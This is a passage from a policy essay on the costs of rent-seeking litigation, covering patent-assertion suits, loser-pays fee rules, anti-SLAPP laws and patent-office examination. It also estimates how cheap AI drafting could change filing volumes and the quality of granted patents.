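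Most of the $19 billion is money that moved from patients, insurers and taxpayers to AbbVie. The net loss includes treatment that patients went without because of the price, but the committee didn't estimate how much treatment that was. US revenue from Humira was $16 billion in 2020. If competition had led to 5 percent more treatment that year, the extra treatment would have been worth at most about $800 million, minus the cost of making it.

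Some research spending may also count toward the net loss. AbbVie reported spending $5.19 billion on Humira research from 2009 to 2018, and the committee found that a large portion went to "enhancements" meant to limit competition. According to one internal presentation, one aim of the strategy was to "raise barriers to competitor ability to replicate". The money wasn't wasted where an enhancement also helped patients.

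### Can rent-seeking slow growth?

These estimates leave out what the people involved would otherwise have been doing. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) models an economy where people choose to be workers, entrepreneurs or rent-seekers. The most able entrepreneur determines how much technology improves each year, and everyone else then copies the improvement. Suppose the most able person could improve technology by 5 percent a year but becomes a rent-seeker, and the best remaining entrepreneur manages 3 percent. After thirty years, the economy would be 2.4 times its original size instead of 4.3 times.

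In the model, rent-seeking also employs people who could have produced something, and it takes part of entrepreneurs' profits, which discourages them from starting companies. Both effects lower the level of income, but only the loss of the most able people permanently lowers the growth rate.

The damage can also compound. New products often depend on customers getting richer, so slow growth makes innovation pay less relative to rent-seeking, and more talented people switch to rent-seeking. In a later paper, *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (1993), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argue that rent-seeking has increasing returns, which can trap an economy in a bad state. An overloaded court could work this way if each new weak suit left judges less time to catch the others.

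The evidence for the talent argument is thin. Murphy and his co-authors compared dozens of countries, using the share of students in law as a stand-in for rent-seeking. According to the Mercatus Center, they found that annual growth was 0.78 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in that share. But students may choose law because a slow economy offers few other good careers. Lawyers also do work that entrepreneurs need, such as writing contracts and protecting property.

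For simplicity, the 1991 model assumes that rent-seeking technology never improves. AI breaks that assumption, but the effect on talent depends on how. A rent-seeker's share of the total prize is

A·G(H) ÷ the sum of A·G(H) for all rent-seekers,

where A is the person's ability, H is the help they hire and G(H) is how much that help produces. If AI doubles everyone's G, the doubling cancels out, much as equal cost cuts do in Tullock's contest. The shares stay the same, and nobody has a new reason to change careers.

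AI would matter more if it changed how quickly extra help stops being useful. In the model, the most able people go wherever they can apply their talent to the largest operation. A lawyer who could supervise twenty associates might be able to supervise AI agents working on thousands of claims, which would make rent-seeking more attractive to the people whose career choices determine growth. But an entrepreneur can also use AI agents to run a bigger company, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger. If AI also does more of the inventing, growth will depend less on which careers talented people choose.

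### Three scenarios

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts, of the extra cost per year compared with a starting point of 2,500 NPE suits, roughly the number filed in 2025. Each suit costs the defendant $400,000 in legal fees, costs the patent owner $200,000 and leads to a payment of $1.3 million. The figures for the defendant's legal fees and the payment are close to Bessen and Meurer's averages for smaller companies, so they are probably too high.

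**AI changes little.** Owners already sue the most profitable targets, and AI doesn't reduce official fees or the cost of a trial. In this scenario, suits rise by 5 percent, and both sides spend whatever they save on more argument, so the legal bill per suit stays the same. No drug faces competition later than it would have, because drafting costs weren't limiting the big patent thickets. The 125 extra suits use up $75 million and transfer about $160 million between the parties. The result depends on how many suits the lower cost brings in. If suits rose by 20 percent, the extra ones would use up $300 million.

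**AI leads to many small claims.** Suppose firms send a million targeted demand letters a year, about sixty times the number of businesses MPHJ wrote to. Each letter costs $2 to send and takes $300 of the recipient's time or legal fees, and one recipient in 200 pays $5,000. Owners also bring 5,000 extra small suits, each costing the owner $13,000 and the defendant $15,000, and 76 percent of them settle for $25,000. In total, recipients and defendants pay $120 million to settle claims. The letters and suits also take $442 million in time and expenses, of which $300 million is the cost of responding to letters. If a chatbot could tell recipients which letters to ignore and cut the cost of responding to $50 per letter, the $442 million would fall to $192 million.

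**AI overloads courts and agencies.** In this scenario, decisions take six months longer, and rivals of drugs with $20 billion in combined annual sales stay off the market for that time. Competition would have cut buyers' costs by 30 percent and increased treatment by 5 percent, so the delay moves $3 billion from buyers to drug companies and prevents treatment worth up to $500 million. If the delay also costs the parties a combined $2,000 per case in about 250,000 ordinary federal civil cases, they lose another $500 million.

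| Illustrative scenario | Money moved | Resources used up | Lost treatment | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | $160 million | $75 million | None | How many more suits owners file |
| Many small claims | $120 million | $442 million | None | What it costs to respond to a letter |
| Overload | $3 billion | $500 million | Up to $500 million | Whether rivals must stay out during the delay |

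Overload could arrive suddenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to 1 ÷ (capacity − new cases). If a court can decide 1,000 cases a month, an increase from 900 new cases a month to 950 doubles the wait. But judges can decide simple cases faster, and federal courts have so far kept up with the rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers.

But delay only rewards a filer who benefits while a decision is pending. If the law let rivals sell in the meantime, the drug losses in the third scenario would disappear. For generics, the 2007 rule on petitions and the thirty-month limit on how long a suit can block approval already restrict this kind of delay. Most patent-assertion firms would lose from slower courts, because defendants keep selling their products while the firms wait for their money.

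The table leaves out lost innovation, which could be larger than everything in it. If 100 more public companies a year settled with NPEs and each cut its research by $164 million, the total cut would be $16.4 billion. The loss to society would be the value of that research minus its cost. Nobody knows how much of the $164 million cut the suits caused.

### Cheaper defense and valid claims

The first scenario assumes that the parties spend everything they save. If defendants' legal fees instead fell by 15 percent, they would save $150 million a year on the existing 2,500 suits, twice what the extra suits use up. Whether defendants can keep those savings depends partly on judges, who can limit how much work one side makes for the other.

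AI could also help people with good claims. Schwartz and Kesan argue that legal costs have to be weighed against what lawsuits achieve, since otherwise every criminal defense would count as waste.

Suppose an inventor uses AI to bring a valid claim that was once too expensive to pursue, and wins $200,000 after each side spends $50,000 on the case. The $200,000 is a transfer, but the $100,000 in legal costs is a loss unless the suit encourages invention or deters copying.

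Bessen and Meurer doubt that assertion firms pass that test. They argue that so little of the money reaches small inventors that the suits would increase innovation only if those inventors were about ten times as innovative per dollar as the companies sued. In the example, the defendant loses $250,000 and the inventor keeps $150,000, so the inventor would need to be only about 1.7 times as innovative. The case for these suits would be stronger still if companies that used to ignore inventors' letters began to take licences without being sued, because neither side would then pay for a lawsuit.

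## Would making losers pay deter abusive suits?

Nuisance suits depend on the American rule, under which each side pays its own legal costs. Root's *Attorney Fee-Shifting in America* describes a man who won a libel case and then complained in the New York Times that it had cost him $5,134.80. Under the English rule, which most Western countries use in some form, the loser also pays the winner's costs, up to a reasonable limit.

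US patent law is somewhere in between. Section 285 of the Patent Act lets a judge award lawyers' fees to the winner "in exceptional cases". For years the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, made such awards hard to get. *Trends in Attorney Fees and Sanctions Decisions in 2020 Q4* (Lavenue, Cassady and colleagues, 2021) explains that the winner had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, either serious misconduct or a baseless case brought in bad faith. The Supreme Court loosened the test in *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* (2014). A judge may now award fees if a case "stands out from others" because of how weak the loser's position was or how unreasonably it behaved, and the winner only has to show that this is more likely than not.

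### How often do patent losers pay?

Winners asked for fees more often after the *Octane* decision. *Fee Awards Loom Large In Patent Law 3 Years After Octane* (Davis 2017) reports 93 and 109 motions in the two years before the decision, and 170 and 187 in the two years after. Judges' willingness to grant them changed less. Lavenue and colleagues put the success rate at about 30 percent before the decision and 33 percent after, though an earlier article from the same law firm, Finnegan, reported a rise from 20–25 percent to 36 percent.

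IPWatchdog's *Examining Octane Fitness Five Years On* (2019) counted about 585 decisions over five years and also found a success rate of 33 percent. But that figure includes motions by patent owners, some of them against defendants who never appeared in court. In the last 14 months of the count, patent owners won 46 percent of their motions and accused infringers only 25 percent. Rates also varied widely between courts, from 56 percent in the Northern District of California to 12 percent in the Eastern District of Texas, where non-practicing entities (NPEs) now file about half of their suits. The samples for individual courts are small, but the difference gives a plaintiff worried about fees a reason to prefer the Texas court.

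*Patent Fee-Shifting Often Leaves Prevailing Parties Unpaid*, by Shartzer and Carrigan, two lawyers at Fish & Richardson, has the best count of fee awards against patent owners. They found 82 between June 2017 and June 2022, including 52 against NPEs, or about ten a year against NPEs. NPEs filed roughly 2,100 suits in 2024, so perhaps one NPE suit in 200 ends in a fee award. The risk is higher for an owner who refuses to settle, because most suits end before either side wins.

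Judges tolerate much aggressive behavior as normal in patent cases. IPWatchdog's article describes courts that refused to award fees for "bitter discovery disputes" and unreasonably low settlement offers. These courts were more willing to award fees where the owner was plainly suing to get settlements. In one drug case, the patent owner kept 35 claims alive until two weeks before trial, then dropped two patents two business days before trial. The judge awarded fees, which is rare in suits over generic drugs.

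Whiteford's *Patent Fee-Shifting after mCom, Realtime and Dragon* (2026) describes three recent Federal Circuit decisions that make fee awards harder to get and keep. In mCom, from May 2026, the court agreed that the patent was invalid but cancelled a $33,986 fee award and a $50,620 penalty against the owner's lawyer, because losing doesn't make a case exceptional. It also refused to infer a nuisance strategy from the owner's other lawsuits without evidence about them. In Realtime, from 2024, it held that warning signs count against an owner only if they relate to the reason the owner lost. In Dragon, also from 2024, it held that a defendant who chooses to challenge the patent at the patent office can't recover the cost of that challenge as part of the lawsuit's fees. A full inter partes review, one such challenge, costs $300,000 or more, so a defendant who wins both the challenge and the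 lawsuit can still lose a large sum.

### One weak suit under different rules

In the earlier example, a plaintiff with a 5 percent chance of winning $1 million would spend $20,000 on the case, while the defendant would spend $400,000. Under the American rule, the plaintiff expects to gain $30,000. If the loser always pays, the plaintiff has a 95 percent chance of owing the defendant $400,000. The expected bill is $380,000, so a plaintiff who could pay it would not sue.

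If judges award fees after only 5 percent of losses, the expected bill falls to $19,000 and the plaintiff is $11,000 ahead again. The suit becomes unprofitable only if judges award fees after at least about 8 percent of losses and the plaintiff pays them.

Suppose the loser always pays, but the plaintiff is a shell company with $10,000 in the bank. Its backers spend $20,000 on the case and can lose at most another $10,000. Their expected loss from that second amount is $9,500, which leaves the suit worth $20,500 to them. The suit also keeps nearly all of its settlement value, because the defendant would still pay up to $440,500 to avoid it, compared with $450,000 under the American rule.

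Even a solvent plaintiff can often avoid fees by dropping the case before any ruling, because Section 285 allows fees only for a winner and such a withdrawal usually leaves the defendant without a win. Lavenue and colleagues describe an exception. Realtime, a patent owner, sued Netflix in Delaware, dropped the case when the judge there ruled against related patents, and sued again in California the same day. When Realtime dropped the California cases too, the judge treated the second withdrawal as a loss and awarded Netflix $409,402.50. An owner who had dropped the first suit and not sued again would probably have owed nothing. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the nuisance plaintiff plans to drop the suit if the defendant fights.

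### Collecting from a shell company

Shartzer and Carrigan found out what happened to 58 of the 82 awards in their sample. Patent owners never paid 21 of those 58, which were worth $12 million in total. NPEs left 47 percent of the awards against them unpaid, compared with 16 percent for companies that make products. Paid and unpaid awards were about the same size, at $600,000 on average, so award size doesn't explain why NPEs paid less often. Shartzer and Carrigan suspect that many of the NPEs were thinly funded companies that investors had set up to shield themselves.

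Collecting a fee award can take another long fight. Google won $820,000 in fees from a patent owner called Max Sound and eventually got the court to make the company's officers liable too. Google still hadn't received the money when Shartzer and Carrigan wrote, and by then a different company had sued it over the same patent. In another case, the technology company NCR accepted the patent itself instead of $110,000.

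The owner's lawyers usually have more money than a shell does. But Sterne Kessler's *2024 Federal Circuit IP Appeals* notes that the Dragon decision also ruled out charging a section 285 award to the losing side's lawyers. A separate law, section 1927, lets courts charge lawyers, but only for the extra costs they cause by unreasonably dragging out a case. In EscapeX v. Google, the judge ordered the patent owner to pay $191,302 for filing the suit without a serious investigation. EscapeX and its law firm then contested that order on weak grounds, and the judge made both of them liable for another $63,525. The law firm owed money only for prolonging the case, not for filing it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Lets Google Recoup Fees From Patent Owner, Attorney* (2026).

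A bond avoids the collection problem because the plaintiff puts up the money first. From 2014, Vermont, Idaho, North Carolina and other states passed laws that let courts require one in some patent disputes. In 2022, the chipmaker Micron asked an Idaho court to require a $15 million bond from Longhorn IP, a patent owner. Longhorn argued that federal law overrides the state law. But an inventor with a good claim and no savings can't post a bond either.

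Requiring plaintiffs to disclose who owns and funds them costs honest plaintiffs much less. In April 2022, Chief Judge Colm Connolly of the federal court in Delaware ordered parties in his cases to disclose outside funding. A patent owner with ties to IP Edge asked the Federal Circuit to block his inquiry and lost that December. IP Edge retreated from quick, high-volume suits after the inquiry. This involved only one firm and one judge, and patent owners can file in courts that don't require disclosure. Still, the retreat is better evidence of deterrence than anything in the fee-award statistics, perhaps because the people behind the shell companies stood to lose more from exposure than the money those companies held.

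### Sanctions, repeat filers and filing fees

Judges can also punish lawyers and litigants under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which requires a reasonable inquiry before filing. The defendant has to send a warning first, and the plaintiff then has 21 days to withdraw the filing without penalty. If a firm used AI to file 100 thinly researched complaints and five defendants sent warnings, it could withdraw those five complaints and keep negotiating with the other 95 defendants. Lavenue and colleagues counted 39 decisions on sanctions outside section 285 in patent cases in the last quarter of 2020. Over half were about discovery, and judges granted sanctions in 26 percent of the 39.

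Someone who files many cases can look unremarkable in any one of them. In a suit by Cedar Lane Technologies, a judge became suspicious of a lawyer who had missed a hearing and asked for a list of his other cases in the district. The lawyer had led 29 of them without getting the court's permission to practice there or paying the fee. Court staff with decent search software could find such patterns without waiting for someone to miss a hearing.

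An order like the one to shred Sauve's filings can stop one known person, but a fee award against a company can come after it has already filed many suits. According to Finnegan, eDekka had sued more than 200 defendants in two years before a Texas judge ordered it to pay fees in 2015. After mCom, a defendant who wants to use a patent owner's other suits as evidence of a nuisance strategy will need to show what happened in them, which can be hard because settlements are usually confidential.

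A higher filing fee wouldn't require anyone to prove misconduct, because the court collects it from every plaintiff at the start. In the earlier example of quick-settlement suits, AI lowered the average settlement at which the owner breaks even from about $30,000 to $17,000. An extra fee of $9,500 per suit would raise it back to $30,000. To spare people with one good claim, a court could refund the fee to winners, or charge it only from a plaintiff's tenth suit in a year onward. The second option would again require knowing who is behind each company.

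### What happened when Florida tried it

Florida used the English rule for medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985. Snyder and Hughes (1990) found that patients dropped 53.9 percent of claims under the rule, compared with 43.5 percent without it. In *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, Hughes and Snyder (1995) found that plaintiffs under the rule won more of their trials and received larger awards and settlements. They concluded that the claims that had not been dropped must have been better on the whole.

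Helland and Yoon (2014) retested these findings with more data in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*. The rule also changes which cases settle and which go to trial, so a simple comparison of awards can mislead. To address this, they calculated the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data. Under the rule, the median jury award rose from $225,000 to at least $335,000 (in 2011 dollars). The average settlement also rose, though that result didn't hold under their most extreme assumptions. They found no clear change in defendants' legal costs.

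Helland and Yoon did not replicate the original study's finding that patients dropped more claims under the English rule. In their sample, patients dropped 32.9 percent of claims under the English rule and 35.6 percent under the American one, and the rate was still lower under the English rule when they imitated the original study's sample. The English rule may have kept patients with weak cases from making claims at all. That would explain the larger payments, but researchers can't count the claims that patients never made.

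Florida's doctors had lobbied for the rule, but by 1985 they wanted it repealed. They said it had sharply raised legal spending, and pointed to a case in which a doctor had to pay a patient's lawyers several million dollars. The experiment involved lawsuits that were expensive to bring and insured defendants, so it is a reasonable test of whether fee shifting improves the mix of claims but a poor guide to how it would affect shell companies using cheap software.

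### Poor claimants with good cases

The main objection to fee shifting is that it deters people who would probably win but can't afford to lose. Suppose an inventor has a 70 percent chance of winning $100,000 and would spend $5,000 on the case, while the defendant would spend $250,000. Under the American rule, the case is worth $65,000 to the inventor on average. Under the English rule, the inventor has a 30 percent chance of having to pay both sides' costs, $255,000 in total, so the case loses $6,500 on average. A shell company with the same claim would still sue, because it has no assets to pay the defendant's costs.

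According to a University of Akron article, the House passed a bill in December 2013 to make fee shifting mandatory in patent cases, but it never became law. When the same text was reintroduced in 2015, an IPO white paper (2015) reported concern that such laws would have a chilling effect on small businesses and individual inventors.

Cheap drafting makes this objection stronger. In Helland and Yoon's model, the English rule makes a claim more valuable only if the plaintiff's chance of winning is above

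defendant's cost ÷ (plaintiff's cost + defendant's cost).

When both sides spend the same amount, a loser-pays rule benefits any plaintiff with a better than even chance of winning. When the plaintiff spends $20,000 and the defendant spends $400,000, the rule benefits only a plaintiff with a more than 95 percent chance. As the plaintiff's own costs shrink, the plaintiff recovers less by winning but still owes the defendant the same amount after losing.

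Capping the award helps a good deal. If the loser pays at most $50,000 of the winner's costs, the inventor's case is worth $53,500, and the 5 percent suit still loses about $17,500. A small award that a losing plaintiff is sure to pay deters more than a large one that judges rarely grant. But the cap shouldn't depend on what the plaintiff spent. If it equaled the plaintiff's own costs, the expected bill in the 5 percent suit would be $19,000, too little to stop it, and if AI cut those costs to $1,000, the expected bill would be only $950.

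Texas has a narrower loser-pays rule. Under Rule 91a, which Karsten and Bateman (2016) examine, a defendant can ask a judge to dismiss a baseless claim early, and the side that loses the motion can owe the other side's costs for it. Covering only the motion keeps the amounts small, and the risk of having to pay also discourages defendants from filing hopeless motions.

Another option is to shift fees in one direction only, so that patent-assertion firms pay when they lose but individuals never do. This would protect the inventor. But one-way fee shifting can encourage weak suits if it favors the people who bring them. Florida used to make insurers pay the fees of customers who beat them in court, while customers who lost owed nothing. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a business-friendly advocacy group, says this encouraged lawyers to bring flimsy or trivial claims. Florida repealed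 the rule in 2023. The group is not neutral, but the incentive it describes is real.

Limiting fee shifting to companies, or to plaintiffs who file many suits, seems to fit this problem best. This would exempt most of the new plaintiffs without lawyers, who couldn't pay an award anyway. It fails if a firm can put each patent in a new company that counts as a first-time filer, so a requirement to disclose ownership has to come first.

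### Suits against critics

Anti-SLAPP laws combine fee shifting with early dismissal. The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024, covering civil cases with a cross-border element. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, require a plaintiff to put up security for costs, and order someone who brought an abusive case to pay the defendant's legal bill. Early dismissal reduces what the defendant has to spend on the case, while an award years later can only reimburse money already spent.

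Member states had until May 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most missed the date. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final laws in seven of the 26 countries the directive binds: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Hungary hadn't started, and the Dutch draft changed only one provision, on security for costs. In July, the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain (*Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, EAPIL, 2026).

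Several of the laws introduced since then are narrow. Croatia's parliament passed one in June, but the opposition warned that plaintiffs would switch to criminal complaints (Delač, *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi*, 2026). Italy's government issued a decree in the autumn that campaigners say leaves nine cases in ten unprotected (OBCT, *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*, 2026). The gap in protection between domestic and cross-border cases is a large part of the problem, since most of these suits involve a plaintiff and a critic in the same country. Austria's bill would cover both, but it was still a draft on November 30, when press freedom groups asked for tougher penalties in a letter published by Komarova (*Austria*, 2026).

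### When filing costs almost nothing

The table shows the minimum chance of winning $1 million that makes suing worthwhile for a plaintiff, if the defendant spends $400,000. The shell company again has $10,000.

| Plaintiff's cost | Each side pays its own | Plaintiff pays after 1 loss in 20 | Loser always pays, plaintiff is a shell | Loser always pays, plaintiff is solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
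| $100,000 | 10% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| $20,000 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 28.6% |

Under the American rule, only the plaintiff's own cost deters weak claims, and cheap drafting removes that deterrent. Consistent fee shifting deters a plaintiff who can pay, and its effect hardly depends on the plaintiff's own cost. In the two middle columns, which are closer to what US patent owners face now, the minimum chance of winning that justifies a suit falls almost as far as it does without fee shifting. If AI also cut the defendant's cost to $100,000, the solvent plaintiff's minimum in the $20,000 row would drop from 29.6 to 10.7 percent, because a losing plaintiff would owe less.

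These rules don't apply to demand letters like MPHJ's if the sender never sues, because without a lawsuit there is no losing party to charge. A fixed penalty for unsupported demands would deter such letters better than fee shifting, if someone can find the sender.

Fee shifting also does little to deter drug companies from suing to delay a rival. In the earlier example, a thirty-month delay was worth up to $750 million in sales. Under the English rule, a company that lost might also have to pay the rival's legal bill of about $3.6 million, equal to about four and a half days of those sales.

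## Can patent offices stop weak patents before they are granted?

Fee shifting only matters once somebody has sued. If an examiner rejects the application for a patent on an obvious tablet coating, the drug company has no patent to sue over, and no rival has to spend $774,000 challenging it. An American examiner has, on average, about 19 hours to read the application, search for prior art, write a rejection and answer the applicant's arguments.

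An examiner must grant a patent unless they can explain in writing why the application doesn't deserve one, so running out of time favors the applicant. Obviousness takes the longest to show. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with one earlier document that describes all of it, but showing that it is obvious usually requires piecing together several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have combined them.

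A rejection may not end the matter either. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, pointed out that a rejected applicant can refile as often as it likes, so an examiner's only sure way to be done with a persistent applicant is to grant the patent. In the 1990s, 28.4 percent of applications were continuations or other follow-ups to earlier applications. Examiners also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they get bonuses for output and speed but not for quality, according to Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025). Each extra round costs the applicant a fee and a lawyer's time. If AI learns to write good replies to examiners, which it mostly can't yet, applicants will spend less to keep trying until an examiner gives in.

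### What happens when examiners have less time?

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses the fact that each promotion on the patent office's pay scale cuts an examiner's time per application by 10 to 15 percent. For an application on artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

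Researchers followed about 9,000 patent examiners through 1.4 million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better ones. As examiners rose from pay grade GS-7 to GS-14 and their time per application halved, their grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. The average grant rate was 68 percent. Examiners with less time also searched less for prior art and made fewer obviousness rejections.

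Experience doesn't seem to explain the increase in examiners' grant rates, because the rates jumped at promotion and then drifted down at the top grade. The last two promotions also bring less supervision, which could raise grant rates by itself, but the rates rose at earlier promotions too.

The extra patents that come with a higher grant rate seem to cover weaker inventions, not good ones that examiners had been rejecting. Owners were less likely to keep these patents in force, and later patents cited them less. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) found that the European and Japanese offices were 7 percentage points less likely to allow an invention if the American examiner who had approved it was at pay grade GS-14 instead of GS-7.

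In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) estimate that giving examiners 50 percent more time would also lower the chance that a secondary drug patent is invalid by 10 percentage points. They find no such effect for patents on active ingredients, where an examiner can search for an exact chemical structure. In their simulation, a year of these longer reviews would bring generic competition forward by a total of 18.5 years, or about a year each for nearly 19 drugs. That total depends on several other estimates, including how long each invalid patent delays a generic.

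### Is more examination worth the money?

Lemley argued in 2001 that examining every patent application more carefully isn't worth the cost. He estimated that at most 2 percent of patents are ever litigated and about 5 percent earn royalties, so it is cheaper to examine those few carefully in court than to do the same for every application at the patent office. He calculated that doubling examiners' time would add $1.52 billion a year to the cost of getting patents. He guessed that the office would then grant 10 percent fewer patents, which would save a tenth of the $2.62 billion spent on patent suits and licensing.

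In their 2019 article, Frakes and Wasserman replaced his guesses with estimates from their promotion data.

| Effect of doubling examiners' time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
| Yearly cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Yearly savings | $262 million | $904 million |

The two cost figures measure different things. Lemley's figure includes higher legal bills for applicants, who would have more rejections to answer. Frakes and Wasserman count only the office's expenses and expect applicants to save $301 million, because a careful first review means fewer rounds of argument. Without that saving, the benefits come to $603 million, slightly less than the cost. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, questions whether the saving is certain and whether the office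 could find enough new examiners of the same quality.

Neither total includes the higher prices people pay because of invalid patents. For drugs, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) find that the gain to consumers alone would far exceed the cost of the extra hours. The case for more time is therefore strongest for secondary drug patents and less certain for patents in general.

Lemley's argument holds only if most patents are neglected. If cheap AI searches end that neglect, as Freilich predicts, each mistake at the patent office will cost more. By Lemley's figures, spending on suits and licences would have to grow almost sixfold before doubling examiners' time paid for itself. If the extra time prevented 27 percent of patents instead of 10 percent, spending would only have to double. The number of patent suits hasn't risen nearly that much so far.

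### Has AI brought a flood of applications?

The USPTO received 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before, according to its director's testimony to Congress, *Statement of John A. Squires* (Squires, 2026). The USPTO had forecast growth of 1.5 percent for fiscal 2026. *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (Davis, 2026) reports a different count, in which applications fell 9 percent in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019.

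Neither count shows a large surge in applications, and the different twelve-month periods may explain part of the disagreement between them. Fees rose in January 2025, and applications filed in late 2024 to avoid the increase count toward fiscal 2025 but not calendar 2025. The second count may also rely on published applications. The office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so a count of publications in 2025 would mostly cover applications drafted in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

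The backlog of unexamined applications doesn't show one either. It grew from under 599,000 in 2020 to about 838,000 in January 2025, mostly before AI could draft a usable application. It then fell to 776,995 in April 2026, according to the USPTO, and to about 756,000 in August, according to GAO's November 2026 report, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*. But the shrinking backlog is weak evidence of how many people are filing, because the office was also making its examiners work faster.

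AI could be adding work that these figures miss. Applicants may be filing about as many applications as before, but with longer descriptions and more claims, and contesting each one harder. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports a sharp rise in requests to continue examination after a final rejection, which don't count as new applications. Law360 links the rise partly to the shrinking backlog, since an applicant can't ask for another round until an examiner has finished the first.

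The way the patent office reduced its backlog may matter more than any effect AI has had on filings so far. Wolf Greenfield's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) reports that the office now expects examiners to meet 100 percent of their production goals, up from 95 percent. That leaves about 5 percent less time per application. If halving the time raises grant rates by 9 to 19 points, a 5 percent cut might raise them by about one point, or nearly 5,000 extra patents a year. Examiners would have rejected those 5,000 if they had more time. The 2 percent rise in applications would produce about 6,000 extra patents, but most of them should be no weaker than usual. The effect of the higher goal is smaller if many examiners were already meeting it.

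The USPTO says it is beating all its quality targets for the year. GAO is less confident, noting that the office has cut training and that the share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025. If examiners keep leaving at that rate, GAO thinks the office is unlikely to get the backlog below 599,000 before 2031.

### Remedies and how applicants might respond

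An applicant can run a draft through commercial search software, see which earlier documents come up, and revise the draft before filing. The table shows how that would affect five possible remedies.

| Remedy | Filer's cost | Office's cost | If applicants test their drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI search for examiners | Unchanged | Lower | Rewording may hide prior art |
| More time per application | Higher, if fees pay for it | Higher | Examiners can look past the wording |
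| Fees on late continuations and extra claims | Higher | Lower, if people file less | No change |
| Duty to disclose AI use | Barely higher | Slightly higher | No change |
| Duty to search before filing | Higher, though AI reduces it | Lower | Applicants may pick a search that finds little |

Since July 2025, examiners at the US patent office (USPTO) have had to use its AI search tools on every application. The tools can find documents that a rushed examiner would miss, but the examiner still has to explain why those documents make the invention obvious. The law firm OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO* describes an apparent surge in rejections that combine five or more documents, and suggests that examiners may be picking documents from the tool's ranked list and combining them. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from lawyers who represent applicants, but such rejections may not survive a good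 reply.

The main search tool compares only text, not drawings, so an applicant might hide a familiar invention by describing it in unusual words. Suppose one old document would defeat the application, and each rewording has an independent 20 percent chance of pushing it out of the search results. An applicant who tries ten rewordings has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one that works. A rival with more time might still find the document later, but at its own expense.

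The patent office can make it harder for applicants to hide prior art from its search through careful wording if it searches from its own summary of the invention instead of the applicant's text. Its SCOUT tool already uses language models to summarize applications for examiners. Applicants also have a legal duty to disclose relevant prior art they know about. An applicant who finds a damaging document while testing a draft and hides it breaks that duty, and the software's logs could be used to prove it in a later lawsuit. Testing does no harm if the applicant responds by narrowing the claims to what is new.

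In October 2025, the USPTO began a pilot called ASAP! that shared search results with applicants. Before the examiner started work, participants got a list of up to ten documents that might cause problems for their claims, so they could fix or drop those claims early. The pilot had room for 1,600 applications, but OBWB reports that only 169 applicants asked to join and the office accepted 76. The low take-up doesn't show that the searches were bad, because an applicant who hopes to get a weak patent has little reason to volunteer. GAO found in 2025 that the USPTO had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of 14 pilots.

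AI could give examiners more time without new hiring. If it saved six of the 19 hours per application, examiners could spend them on the hardest questions, or the office could raise their quotas by almost half. So far the office has emphasized speed. In October 2026, the acting commissioner for patents said that AI agents could help shorten the whole review to one year (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

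Hiring enough examiners to double the time spent on each application would cost about $1,500 per application, based on Frakes and Wasserman's total, on top of the current $2,000 in initial fees. In a proposal published by the Hamilton Project (2023), they suggest raising examination fees and abolishing the fee an applicant pays when a patent issues, which would make the office less dependent on money it receives only when it grants a patent. They would also limit repeat applications, which is the most direct way to stop applicants from wearing examiners down.

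Since January 2025, applicants have had to pay surcharges on continuations filed more than six or nine years after the original. The $4,000 charged after nine years may offset most or all of what AI saves on drafting a continuation. That might deter someone from filing a marginal patent on a product with small sales, but it won't deter the maker of a drug with $500 million in annual sales, for which one more patent was worth about $2.5 million in the earlier example. Owners can also avoid some surcharges by filing several continuations just before the six-year mark, which AI makes easier.

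Fees on large claim sets discourage padding, but they too are the same for a good claim as for a bad one. Applicants may also switch to a cheaper type of filing. Wolf Greenfield notes that a second request for continued examination now costs more than a new application, which gives a rejected applicant a reason to file a continuation instead. Fees also don't deter people who never pay them, such as the filers Squires describes, who submit large numbers of spurious applications that the office still has to process.

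The US patent office can't adjust its fees quickly. David Kappos, who ran the office from 2009 to 2013, told Congress in September that a fee change generally takes about two years (*Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*, 2026). He was asking Congress to renew the office's power to set fees. AI prices and abilities can change a lot in two years.

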